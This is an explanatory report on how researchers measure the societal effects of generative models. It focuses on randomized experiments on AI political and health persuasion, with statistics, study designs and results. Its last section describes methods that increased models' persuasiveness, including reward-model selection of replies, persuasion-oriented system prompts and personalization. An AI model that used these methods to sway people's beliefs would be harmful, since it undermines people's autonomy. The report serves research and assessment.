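# Assessing the societal impact of generative models: persuasion, misinformation and human-like behaviour in text and images

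## What a societal impact assessment measures

A societal impact assessment is a structured attempt to judge how an AI model affects people and institutions once large numbers of people use it. This report covers models that generate text, images or both. Developers train them on large collections of writing and pictures, then offer them to the public through a chatbot or an image tool. Companies, governments and academics try to work out whether using these models changes what people believe, whom they trust and how they act.

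A generative model has no single purpose, which makes it harder to assess than, say, a drug with one approved use. People use the same model to draft cover letters, argue about immigration and find company when they are lonely. A false statement that is harmless in a short story may do a lot of harm in an answer about medication. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) therefore separates the AI model, which is the component on its own, from the AI system, which is a model placed in an application. Much of what matters for society appears only in the system, because it depends on who uses the system and for what.

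### Three levels of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, sorts evaluations into three levels by how much of the context around a model they cover. The capability level covers what the model produces. The human interaction level covers what happens to a person who uses the model or comes across its output. The systemic level covers effects on institutions, markets and public life.

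| Concern | Capability | Human interaction | Systemic impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Whether the model can talk a simulated listener round | Whether real people change their minds after a conversation | Whether public opinion or votes shift |
| False information | How often the model gets factual questions wrong | Whether readers believe the false answer or the fake picture | Whether people stop trusting news, or dismiss genuine evidence as fake |
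| Human-like behaviour | How often the model claims to have feelings | Whether users trust it too much or grow attached to it | Whether trust spreads because friends and colleagues all use it |

An incident in May 2023 involved all three levels. Someone used AI to make a realistic fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon. The picture spread on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly dropped.

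A result at one level does not reliably predict the result at the next. Weidinger and colleagues point out that a video of a scuba-diving cat is false but fools nobody. A genuine photograph with a false caption, however, can mislead many people. Yet when the researchers collected the existing tests in October 2023, most were at the capability level. Three quarters dealt with text, and none covered video.

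The reasons are mostly practical. A developer can rerun an automated test throughout training. Studies with human participants cost more and may be too small to detect slight harms. Systemic effects appear only after a model has been released and widely used for some time, when much else has also changed. The most direct evidence of societal impact therefore tends to come last and is the hardest to attribute to the model.

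Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) had earlier divided the field by type of impact in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*. They define social impact as a system's effect on people and society over any period, with a focus on measurable harm, so the definition mostly excludes benefits. Evaluators can examine seven of their categories in a base system without a particular use in mind: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, privacy, financial cost, environmental cost, and the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content. Five more make sense only in a social setting: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalization and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment.

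Reuel and colleagues used the seven base categories to grade 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. Scores ranged from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to interpret the result). Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. The method probably explains part of that gap, because a release report scores zero on every topic it skips, while an outside paper on bias was written specifically to measure bias. The study did not grade the social categories, which include persuasion and misplaced trust.

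### From a loose idea to a number

A model's persuasiveness cannot be measured directly. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) treat evaluation as a problem of social science measurement and distinguish four levels between a word such as "persuasiveness" and a score.

1. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by the word. "Persuasive" could mean eloquent, hard to argue with, or good at selling things.
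2. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, tied to something observable. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, define persuasion as an intentional effort to influence someone's opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication, with manipulation as a covert subtype. An assessor still has to add which change counts, for instance the average change in agreement with a policy that one conversation causes.
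3. The *instrument* is the procedure. It might consist of a chat about universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), three questions with answers from 1 to 5, and a rule for averaging them.
4. The *measurement* is the number that comes out. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, got 0.49 points from an instrument of this kind.

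Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often go straight from a loosely defined concept to a measurement instrument, which leaves it unclear what the score measures. For example, OpenAI's 2024 risk assessment of its o1 model relied mainly on raters' impressions of how persuasive a message was. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, object that such impressions rarely track whether a message changes anyone's mind. More careful rating would not help, because the problem is how persuasion is defined.

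Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of validity for checking whether an instrument measures what its makers intend. One is convergent validity, which means that instruments for the same concept give similar results. Automated persuasion tests do badly on it. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models and compared the rankings. Among the eight tests that gave stable scores, the average correlation was 0.25, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Seven models ranked first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on two and last on another. Among the five frontier models, the ones regulators care about, average agreement was zero.

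A test has discriminant validity if its scores differ from scores on tests of other things. One of the nine tests asks models to argue for subjective claims, and its ranking correlated at 0.90 with a general measure of knowledge and instruction-following, so it may be measuring little besides general ability. Scores also depend on willingness, because a model that refuses to argue for a falsehood gets zero, the same as one that tries and fails. A low score on such a test is therefore no evidence that a model couldn't persuade people if someone removed its safeguards.

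### Control groups and units

To call a change an effect of the model, a researcher has to know what would have happened without the model. Opinions change over time anyway, and people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot differ from people who don't. Researchers deal with both problems by randomly assigning who gets the persuasive conversation. The groups are then alike on average beforehand, and a later difference too large to be chance is the effect of the conversation. The control group gets either no persuasive content or a stated alternative to it.

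A measured persuasive effect depends on the control used for comparison. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, 5,198 people either watched a video unrelated to immigration, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented students should be allowed to pay in-state college tuition, or chatted about that subject with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chatbot raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale compared with the unrelated video, but made no detectable difference compared with the teacher's video. It would therefore be fair to summarize the same data as showing that AI is persuasive or that it is no more persuasive than a short video.

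Researchers then report effects in several units. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 40% to 45% is 5 percentage points, but a 12.5% relative increase. A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are, and dividing an effect by it lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. An experiment by Velez and colleagues shows how the units relate. They assigned some people to a chatbot that spent eight weeks covertly arguing against their view of universal basic income, and others to a single openly persuasive conversation.

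| Unit | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points, as a yes/no vote | 1 | 21 |

The first two rows imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 scale points. There is no similar fixed rate for converting scale points into percentage points. The last row counts neutral answers as "no", so it depends on how many people are close enough to the cutoff for a small shift to move them across it. It is also the least precise row. The 95% confidence interval for the covert chatbot runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, which is consistent with both no effect and a modest one.

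The odds ratio causes the most confusion. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. If a share *p* of the control group agrees with a statement and the odds ratio is *R*, the share that agrees in the treated group is

*Rp* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)

An odds ratio is very little use for working out how many people changed unless the starting percentage is also known. If half the control group agrees, its odds are 1. An odds ratio of 1.5 then gives the treated group odds of 1.5, which means 60% agree, a gain of 10 percentage points. If only 5% of the control group agrees, its odds are about 0.053. The same ratio gives the treated group odds of about 0.079, which means about 7.3% agree, a gain of about 2.3 points. An odds ratio of 1.5 means roughly "50% more likely"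 only when the outcome is rare.

### From a study to a population

Even a well-measured effect describes only the people in the study. A simple chain links it to society:

**population effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts**

Most experiments measure how persuasive a message is. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on online political messages and propaganda, criticizes this focus because a message that few people see cannot influence many, however persuasive it is.

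Chen and colleagues provide numbers for all three terms. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (about 0.9%) held a conversation of at least two messages. In the group's experiment, the chatbot had raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later, so about 38% of the effect lasted. Multiplying the three terms gives a lasting effect of roughly 0.04 percentage points among people who see the advertisement. If 130 million American adults saw it, it would yield about 57,000 votes, on the generous assumption that every changed answer about tuition counts as a vote.

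Each term is uncertain. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, the covert chatbot mentioned basic income to only 60% of the people assigned to it, even after the researchers added features to prompt talk about economics. Their estimate of 0.034 standard deviations is an intention-to-treat effect, which averages over everyone assigned, whether or not the treatment reached them. If the other 40% were unaffected, the effect on those reached was about 0.057 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Poor reach therefore explains only part of the gap. A passing remark also seems to persuade far less than a whole conversation on the subject.

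The share of the effect that lasts also varies a lot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an effect of 12.9 percentage points straight after the conversation. When the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, the effect was 1.9 points, about a seventh of its original size. If the lasting share is a seventh, the calculation above gives about 21,000 votes instead of 57,000.

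External validity is how far a result holds for people, settings and models outside the study. Chen and colleagues asked twelve experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if it ran as a real YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, did not reduce the chatbot's effect, and estimated the cost of a vote at $100 by video and $48 to $74 by chatbot. With the median answer, the video's cost falls to about $7, which makes it cheaper than the chatbot, so the comparison depends almost entirely on a guess about what happens outside the experiment.

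The chain also leaves out repeated exposure. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), a study of partisan media, describes a common assumption that effects fade after one exposure but build up over many. Velez and colleagues surveyed participants weekly and found no clear sign of a build-up, but with so few mentions per person, they had little chance of seeing one.

Someone convinced by a chatbot may then convince a friend who never used it, and the chain would leave out that friend. Rival messages can offset each other. If two campaigns run equally good chatbots, each may have a real effect in an experiment while the election result stays the same. Weidinger and colleagues warn that mass adoption can eliminate an effect found in a small trial. It can also reveal harms that the trial was too small to detect. A shift of a tenth of a percentage point is undetectable among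 5,000 participants but amounts to 100,000 people in a population of 100 million.

Some damage can't be measured by adding up changed minds. Hardly anyone can have believed for long that there had been an explosion at the Pentagon, so the last term of the chain, and therefore the whole product, would be close to zero. Yet the market had fallen in the meantime.

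## How persuasion is measured in randomized conversations

Much of the evidence on how well AI models persuade comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to chat with a model instructed to change their minds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two such experiments with 19,145 people, seven models and two political issues. All three researchers had also worked on the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that compared a chatbot with a teacher's video.

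### The steps of an experiment

1. *Recruit.* Chen, Kalla and Le used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They recruited 12,988 people in August 2025 and 6,157 in November.
2. *Record the starting view.* Participants rated their agreement with several policies from 1 to 5. Two of these mattered later: in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants, and a rise in the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour.
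3. *Assign at random.* Software put each person in a chat group or a control group.
4. *Hold the conversation.* The model had a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the participant could not see, telling it which side to argue. Participants could move on after 30 seconds, and the software cut them off after 500. In August the median conversation ran to seven turns, with 68 words from the participant and 614 from the model.
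5. *Record the view again.* Participants answered the same question straight after the chat.
6. *Compare the group averages.*

A model that refuses to argue will look unpersuasive, so researchers also check whether it did as instructed. Refusals hardly mattered here, because the models argued the assigned side in every August conversation and Claude declined only once in November, when it discussed both sides instead.

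The last step is a subtraction. If *ȳ* is a group's average answer after the conversation, *s* its standard deviation and *n* the number of people in it, with *T* for the chat group and *C* for the control group, then

**effect = *ȳ*<sub>T</sub> − *ȳ*<sub>C</sub>**

**standard error = √(*s*<sub>T</sub>² / *n*<sub>T</sub> + *s*<sub>C</sub>² / *n*<sub>C</sub>)**

The standard error measures how much the estimated effect would vary by chance if researchers repeated the experiment with new people. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, the chat group averages 58 on a 100-point scale, the control group averages 50, and the standard deviation is 25 in both. The estimated effect is 8 points, and its standard error is √(625/1,000 + 625/1,000) = √1.25, or about 1.12. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 5.8 to 10.2 points.

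Halving that interval by recruiting more people would take four times as many participants. Researchers can also narrow it without recruiting anyone else, by using starting views. Most of the spread in final answers comes from differences that existed before the conversation, and researchers can subtract the part that the starting answer predicts. If starting and final answers correlate at 0.8, this removes 64% of the variance and cuts the standard error to about 0.67. The interval becomes 6.7 to 9.3, as narrow as it would be with nearly 2,800 people in each group and no adjustment.

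Ranking two persuaders is much harder than showing that both work. Say a second model, also tested on 1,000 people, brings its group to 56. Its effect of 6 points is clearly above zero. But the gap between the two models is 2 points with the same standard error of 1.12, so its interval runs from −0.2 to 4.2. Without the adjustment, we can't tell from the experiment which model is better.

### Seven models and one advertisement

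In August, Chen, Kalla and Le tested four models: GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Grok 4 from xAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. On immigration, every model argued for in-state tuition. The control group watched an unrelated 30-second video, and another group watched a 43-second campaign advertisement for the policy. The main outcome was the share of people who agreed with the policy afterwards, counting neutral answers as "no".

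The models raised that share by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 points for the advertisement. Claude had the largest effect (22.4 points), followed by Gemini (20.9), GPT-4.1 (19.0) and Grok (18.8). Each model's estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the differences between neighbours in this list could be due to chance, but the models' average lead over the advertisement is far too large to be due to chance.

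In the minimum wage test, the models argued against the rise and shifted opinion by 13.6 points, but a technical fault meant that participants assigned to the campaign video saw a blank page. Chen, Kalla and Le moved them into the control group and instead used a figure from the 2025 study, in which a similar advertisement had shifted opinion by 9.7 points. The 2025 participants were slightly older and included fewer women, among other differences, so the researchers gave more weight to those who resembled the new sample on ten recorded traits, which lowered the figure to 5.9 points.

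The models were either 1.4 or 2.3 times as persuasive as the advertisement, depending on whether the reweighting is accepted. Reweighting can correct only for the ten traits, not for anything that changed between the two studies. Oddly, the reweighted figure has half the standard error of the original, although reweighting normally reduces precision. The models were more persuasive by either estimate, but this is weaker evidence than the immigration result because participants were not randomly assigned between the models and the video.

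The November experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and, for a second time, Grok 4. It included no advertisement because the researchers reasoned that the older models had already beaten one. The paper's only randomized evidence that models outperform campaign advertising therefore comes from a comparison with one 43-second video on one policy.

In November, unlike earlier, each participant talked to a model that argued against their initial position on a policy, whether they supported or opposed it. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with points on the five-point scale in brackets.

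| Model | For in-state tuition | Against in-state tuition | For a $15 minimum wage | Against a $15 minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4 (0.96) | 7.1 (0.21) | 20.1 (0.41) | 16.2 (0.70) |
| GPT-5 | 22.5 (0.65) | 9.1 (0.37) | 17.5 (0.52) | 14.0 (0.69) |
| Gemini 3 | 25.2 (0.76) | 5.2 (0.21) | 15.2 (0.48) | 13.4 (0.62) |
| Grok 4 | 19.1 (0.57) | 4.9 (0.17) | 13.3 (0.32) | 10.2 (0.56) |

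Averaged over the four columns, Claude comes first at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). Chen, Kalla and Le call the ranking stable, which is fair for last place, since Grok has the smallest effect in every column on both measures. First place is less certain, because the confidence interval for Claude's average runs from 8.7 to 28.6 points and contains the averages of the other three models. The interval is wide because the calculation treats the four columns as a sample of everything a model might argue, and Claude's effect was more than four times as large in the first column as in the second. Two issues are a small basis for generalizing about persuasive ability.

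The two measures also give conflicting results, which affects one of the paper's main findings. In percentage points, every model did better when it argued for the liberal side of an issue. But in scale points, all four models moved people further on the minimum wage when they argued against raising it.

The likely reason is where people started. The average answer on the minimum wage was about 4.1 out of 5, so many supporters must have started at "strongly agree". Someone who drops from 5 to 4 moves a whole scale point but still counts as a "yes". Chen, Kalla and Le committed to the yes/no measure before collecting data and published both, so they could not have picked the more flattering one afterwards. The yes/no measure suits questions about votes, while the full scale is better for judging how far opinions moved.

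The researchers also caution that the difference between liberal and conservative arguments may reflect differences between the participants, since people can't be randomly assigned to start out as supporters or opponents. Opponents of in-state tuition may be easier to persuade than its supporters, whatever the model says to them.

### Choosing the comparison

The chats allowed far more time and attention for persuasion than the advertisement did. At an ordinary speaking pace, a 43-second advertisement has room for about 110 words. The August models typically wrote more than 600, in conversations that could last eight minutes, and participants had to read and reply. The result can therefore help a campaign manager decide what to show a willing audience, but it can't establish whether the model argues better than the person in the advertisement.

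The same problem affects comparisons over time. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found chatbots no more persuasive than 30-to-60-second advertisements on three issues, with the advertisements ahead by 0.06 points on the five-point scale. Chen, Kalla and Le credit the later reversal to more capable models, but the older chatbot also typically wrote only 281 words per conversation, less than half as many as the newer ones. Neither study held length constant, so the newer chatbots may have done better because their arguments were better or because they made more of them.

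Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, set the same three-minute minimum for reading and chatting. They randomly assigned 1,297 parents of children not known to have had the HPV vaccine, which prevents most cervical cancer, to one of four groups. One group got no message, one read government health material, and two chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o, each in a different style. Compared with no message, the government material raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations, the model's usual style raised it by 0.48, and a shorter, more conversational style raised it by 0.33.

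Without the leaflet for comparison, the trial would have reported that the chatbot worked. The comparison suggests that the chatbot is a more complicated way to get the same result as an existing web page. Sehgal and colleagues point to another American trial in which a chatbot beat a government brochure on the same vaccine, but parents in that trial spent substantially longer with the chatbot.

The measured effect of a written message also depends on what it is compared with. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, participants read a model's argument, an ordinary person's argument or a neutral text. The model's arguments typically moved support by 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale compared with the neutral text, and the ordinary people's arguments had about the same effect. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political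 persuasion*, reports on research in which extended chats with AI tempered people's political views no more than a single basic argument from AI did.

The most demanding comparison is with a live human who has an incentive to persuade. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants took a quiz for a reward while a persuader pushed them towards a particular answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than the incentivized humans, whether it pushed the right answer or a wrong one. However, its persuasiveness faded over repeated interactions, while the humans' did not.

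*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* goes furthest in giving human persuaders a fair chance. Its elite competitive debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win a £1,000 prize. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic, so every participant had a conversation and only the persuasion differed. On a 100-point scale, randomly chosen paid workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, the elite debaters by 8.3 and the AI models by about 13.

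Even this comparison does not remove the models' speed advantage. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words almost at once. The researchers then coached the debaters and, separately, held the models to human speed and length. The coached debaters trailed the unrestricted models by 4.1 points and tied with the restricted ones. Whether that makes the models better persuaders depends on whether speed counts as part of the skill. It should count when forecasting the effects of a deployed chatbot, since nobody will slow the chatbot down. The next section covers why speed helps and the large UK experiments on what raises persuasion.

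### Averages across studies

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) pooled 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 people and found AI and human communicators about equally persuasive overall. Its definition of AI included virtual assistants and robot journalists, so the finding is weak evidence about today's chatbots.

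Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, covered only language models. They found seven usable studies with 12 estimates and 17,422 participants. The average advantage of models over humans was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09, which is close to a tie. But about 76% of the variation between the results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average combines settings where models were more persuasive than humans with settings where they were less persuasive.

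The pooled estimate combines different kinds of human persuasion. Nearly half the participants come from the two 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, where the "human persuader" was a recorded video. Most of the other estimates compare single written messages. Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate these influences and found that models did about half a standard deviation better, relative to humans, in conversations than in single messages. But they were estimating six quantities from 12 data points, and they warn that the pattern may be specific to these studies.

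Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynthesis*, gave nearly the same question to a team of AI agents that searches for papers, extracts the numbers and pools them. From eight studies and 20 estimates, the system calculated an advantage of 0.14 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.23. Its question allowed any control message not written by a language model, whereas Hölbling and colleagues required one written by a human. The system also wrongly included a study of which messages people *liked*.

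One analysis found no detectable difference in persuasiveness between models and humans, and the other found that models were more persuasive. Taherinezhad and colleagues regard the two estimates as broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20, but that standard is generous when both estimates are smaller than 0.20.

The search by Hölbling and colleagues ended in May 2025 and covers models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 2026 experiments with live, well-paid opponents are better evidence about current models than either average, and in those experiments the models were clearly more persuasive than their opponents.

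### Guessing, dropping out and taking part for money

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start. It does nothing about how people behave once they know what they've been assigned to.

In one sample conversation from the August experiment, the model opened by introducing itself as an AI designed to discuss and persuade on policy issues. Minutes later, the participant answered for a second time the question they had been discussing. Participants could easily guess what result the researchers hoped for, and some may have changed their answers out of politeness. The control group had no such hint because they watched an unrelated video, so this politeness would inflate the effect measured against that placebo. It should distort the comparison with an advertisement less, because viewers can guess an advertisement's purpose just as easily.

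Researchers have several ways to limit the risk that participants merely give the answer they think is wanted. Sehgal and colleagues recorded parents' starting views about a week before the chat, to separate that question from the one asked afterwards. Others ask again later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that the models' effect was still detectable after five to ten months, and argues that people who were merely giving the desired answer would be unlikely to keep doing so for that long. This is good evidence that some of the original change was real. It doesn't show how much, because most of the effect had gone by then, and the lost part could have been persuasion that faded, politeness that faded, or both.

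Dropout can also bias the results. If a chatbot annoys stubborn people and they leave, the group will look easier to persuade than it was. In the August experiment, final answers were missing for 0.25% of the control group, 0.42% of the advertisement group and between 1.4% and 2.0% of each chat group. These rates are uneven but too small to overturn the main result. Even if everyone missing from the chat groups had answered "no" and everyone missing from the advertisement group "yes", the models' lead of 6.8 points would shrink by only about 2 points.

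The vaccine trial had a bigger problem because dropout was uneven across groups. In the two chatbot groups, 39 and 33 parents opened the second survey but never gave a final answer, compared with 11 in the group with no message and 9 in the leaflet group. Counting those who never came back, about 19% of the chatbot groups were missing. Parents who dropped out were also slightly more hesitant about vaccines at the start.

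Sehgal and colleagues kept everyone in the analysis and filled in each missing answer with 50 plausible ones based on similar parents. They also reran the analysis with extra weight on the kinds of parents who tended to leave, and the conclusions held. Both methods assume that parents who left resemble parents with the same recorded traits who stayed, and no one can verify that from the data.

Lee bounds avoid that assumption. Suppose 96% of one group finishes and only 94% of the other. The researcher removes about 2% of the first group's finishers, once from the highest scores and once from the lowest, and calculates the effect each time. The true effect for people who would have finished in either group should lie between the two results, provided that the treatment does not make some people stay and others leave. In two of the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based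 dialogue*, fewer people dropped out when talking to an AI than to a human. The models' advantage stayed above zero at both bounds.

None of these corrections accounts for people who never signed up. The August sample was 61% female with an average age of about 40, and everyone in it had chosen to take surveys for money. Researchers usually respond by checking whether the effect holds across different types of participant. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the models' advantage was statistically clear in 45 of 49 subgroups. This is reassuring about whether the advantage holds across age, politics and education, but less so about whether it extends to people unwilling to sit through a political argument with a stranger, because the study included no such people.

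Some direct evidence suggests that this willingness matters. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those who had clicked on Facebook and Instagram advertisements, who were already a tiny and unusually interested minority. The eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues found a much smaller effect from covert persuasion in everyday chats, which suggests that the effect can change a lot when people choose the subject themselves.

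## What makes a model persuasive, and what happens to accuracy

To find out why some chatbots persuade better than others, researchers have to vary the model, its training and its instructions separately. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) varied all three in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which they believe was the largest study of AI persuasion at the time. They ran three experiments with UK adults on Prolific from December 2024 to May 2025. The experiments included 42,357 different people, but the reported total is 76,977 because people who joined more than one experiment were counted each time.

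In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, nineteen models argued for 707 positions on political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The researchers report effects in percentage points, which here mean points on this scale, not the share of people who changed sides.

### Conversation against a written message

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting with a model. A message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more. Conversations were therefore about 50% more persuasive than messages, although they also gave the model far more time and words.

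The conversation's lead over the written message had almost disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the first experiment again one month later. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, depending on the set of issues, while the written message kept about half of its effect. In the direct comparison, the conversation's effect had dropped from 8.8 points to 3.2 and the message's from 6.1 to 3.0. The estimates are imprecise enough that the conversation could still lead by a point or more, but they give a campaign that cares about opinion in a month's time little reason to prefer a chatbot to a paragraph of text.

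### Bigger models

Developers usually make a model more capable by using more computing in its initial training. Across 17 models, spanning more than four orders of magnitude in computing, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a straight line:

**predicted gain in points = 1.59 × log<sub>10</sub>(*C*<sub>2</sub> / *C*<sub>1</sub>)**

Here *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> are the amounts of computing used to train two models. Ten times the computing adds about 1.6 points (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1), and a hundred times adds about 3.2.

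The best evidence that larger models are more persuasive comes from open models, which the researchers could train further. They gave each one the same post-training, so that little besides the original model differed. The smallest moved opinion by 1.2 points and the largest by 8.7. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the gain per tenfold increase in size was only 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. That interval is too wide to show that size has stopped mattering. Companies also keep the size of their models secret, and the study's documents contain two estimates for GPT-4o that differ by a factor of four.

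A comparison of two versions of GPT-4o suggests that post-training can matter more than size. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were presumably the same size. It was also more persuasive than xAI's Grok-3, which had used roughly twelve times as much computing by the study's main estimate. Only OpenAI knows what it changed, so the comparison doesn't show which part of post-training made the difference. The claim that this gain exceeds the benefit of a hundredfold increase in computing relies on extending the straight line well past any model in the study.

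### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried two kinds of post-training designed for persuasion. In the first, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.3 points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

The second used a reward model, which is a model that scores another model's output. It worked as follows:

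1. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would change.
2. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies.
3. The reward model predicted the change in belief that each reply would produce.
4. The software sent the reply with the highest prediction, and the participant never saw the others.

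This added 2.3 points to the open models' starting effect of 7.3. A small version of Meta's Llama, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), rose 51%, from 5.9 points to 9.0, which put it level with the August version of GPT-4o. The companies' own models gained only 0.6 points on average.

The difference probably comes from how much the candidates varied, since picking the best of 12 similar replies gains little. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9. Adding candidates therefore increases the gain slowly, whereas halving the spread of scores halves it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial post-training makes a model's replies more consistent, which leaves less variation for the reward model to select from.

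In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that very small models can be fine-tuned to match massive proprietary ones, which is a little misleading. Imitation was the only method that made the small Llama more persuasive by changing the model itself, and it raised the model's effect from 5.9 points to 6.7. The larger gain required a copy of GPT-4o, a massive proprietary model, to choose every reply. A malicious group might manage with a small reward model, but the experiments didn't test one, and the group would still need tens of thousands of recorded conversations to train it.

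### Telling a model how to argue

Changing the system prompt takes far fewer resources. Each persuading model received one of eight instructions at random, including a basic one to be as persuasive as possible. The table gives results from the third experiment, along with the number of fact-checkable claims the models made.

| Instruction | Claims per conversation | Points gained or lost against the basic prompt |
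|---|---|---|
| Present facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Use any of the other strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Basic prompt | 4.3 | 0 |
| Tell stories | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Stress that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Appeal to the listener's moral values | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Draw out the listener's views before arguing | 2.4 | −3.5 |

Across all three experiments, the information prompt (the first row) beat the basic one by 2.3 points, or 27%. The last strategy, deep canvassing, comes from campaigners who talk to voters on their doorsteps. Its poor result may not apply to human campaigners, because people may find a chatbot's interest in their views less sincere.

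Chen, Kalla and Le gave the same information prompt to newer models in their American experiments and found no overall benefit. They measured effects in percentage points of people agreeing with the policy, so only the direction of their results is comparable with the UK figures. The prompt reduced the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 points and that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. It increased the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 and, in the same experiment, that of Grok 4 from 10.4 to 13.7. For Google's Gemini models, it increased the effect slightly in August and reduced it slightly in November.

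Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that the prompt helps some models and harms others. The harm to GPT-4.1 is well outside the margin of error, but the gains for other models are not. In August, Claude and Grok each gained less than one point, and the standard error of each difference was more than one point. The safer conclusion is that the prompt weakened GPT and had no detectable effect on the rest.

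This also can't be a fixed trait of OpenAI's models, because GPT-4.5 gained five points from the information prompt in the third UK experiment. The newer models may already use helpful facts without being told to. The American experiments also covered only two issues, tuition fees and the minimum wage, while the UK experiments covered roughly 700, so the American result could depend on how well factual arguments work for those two issues.

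### Personal data

Concern about personalized political messages grew after reports that Cambridge Analytica had targeted voters in the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US election. Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalization in three ways. They put the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it in the prompt, trained models on conversations that included personal details, and gave those details to the reward model used to select replies. The details included age, education, political party and trust in AI.

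On average, personalization added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no method added a full point. One likely reason for the small gain is that an ordinary conversation is already quite personal, since participants explain what they think and the model can answer them. Personal data might add more to an advertisement, where there is no such exchange.

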